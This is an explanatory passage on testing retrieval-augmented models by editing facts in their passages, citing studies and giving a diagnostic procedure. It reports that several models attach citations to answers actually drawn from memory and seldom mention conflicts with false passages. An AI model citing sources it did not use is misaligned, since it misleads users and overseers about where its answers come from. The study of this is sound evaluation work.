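If we change a fact in a prompt's passage, the passage and the model's learned knowledge support different answers, so the output shows which one the model used. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested six small models this way. The researchers picked a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. An answer with the false value depends on the passages, and one with the original value comes from memory.

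The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered from memory rather than from the passages in 1.2% of the decided cases, compared with 13.3% for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to answers taken from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory.

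The rates depend on the details of the edit. Qwen2.5-7B gave the memorized date instead of the edited one in 4.6% of cases when the edit moved the date by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when it moved the date by 120 to 200 years. An early version of the test left the passage titles unedited, which roughly doubled the measured rates. Qwen2.5-14B also produced a third kind of response in about a quarter of all cases, which included both values and an objection that the source seemed wrong.

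Abbas and colleagues then checked whether attribution scores could identify which answers came from memory without using an altered passage. Leave-one-out reached an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.67. Comparing the probability of the disputed token with all the passages and with none worked better, with an average AUC of about 0.79, but they point out that this comparison measures what the model knew, not what it used to answer.

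A model that keeps the original answer despite an altered passage has clearly learned that answer, but a model that follows the passage may have learned it just as well. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five stronger models on questions that all five could answer without a document. When given a false document, the models adopted its answer in most cases on all but one dataset, with GPT-5.4 and Claude resisting most often. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. *FutureBench* (2026) also finds that models adopt a false passage's answer to questions they had answered correctly without it.

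Brink and colleagues object that such tests infer the source of an answer from the way a model resolves a conflict. The objection is fair because the original passage agreed with what the model had learned, so the model had no conflict to resolve when it wrote the original answer.

### A procedure

1. **Ask without the passage.** Score the original answer again and also generate several new ones. Then repeat this with an unrelated passage in place of the original. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which models abandoned answers they knew in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained other text, even irrelevant text. If the answer appears with an empty prompt but not with the unrelated passage, the model has learned it but may not use it when other text is present.
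2. **Ask with an altered passage.** Choose a fact that the question doesn't mention. Change it by a small, plausible amount in every passage and title, and generate new answers.
3. **Compare the results.** The table shows what each combination allows us to conclude and whether to search the training data.

| Without the passage | With the altered passage | Conclusion | Search the training data? |
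|---|---|---|---|
| The answer disappears | The answer follows the change | The passage supplied the fact | No |
| The answer disappears | The original answer remains | The edit missed a copy, or the rest of the passage helped the model recall or infer the fact | Only if it remains after a second, more thorough edit |
| The answer remains | The original answer remains | The model learned the fact and didn't need the passage, which at most confirms the answer | Yes, if the origin matters |
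| The answer remains | The answer follows the change | Either source was enough, and the passage wins a conflict; which one the model used is unknown | Only to find out how the model could have learned the fact |
| The answer remains | The model gives both values or objects | The model learned the fact and noticed the conflict; which source it used originally is unknown | Only to find out how the model could have learned the fact |

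Suppose we change the sentence about Germany to "Munich is the capital of Germany" and the model answers "Munich". Since the model answers "Berlin" without any passage, either the passage or its learned knowledge was enough to produce the original answer. The test shows that the passage can control the answer, but not that the model needed the passage to answer "Berlin" or that it ignored what it had learned.

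Searching the training data is worthwhile mainly when the model still gives the answer without the passage and the answer is false, private or apparently copied. For a fact as common as Germany's capital, a search would return thousands of texts and explain little. But if a model keeps giving a wrong date after we correct the passage, it may have learned that date from a few documents, which a search has a reasonable chance of finding.
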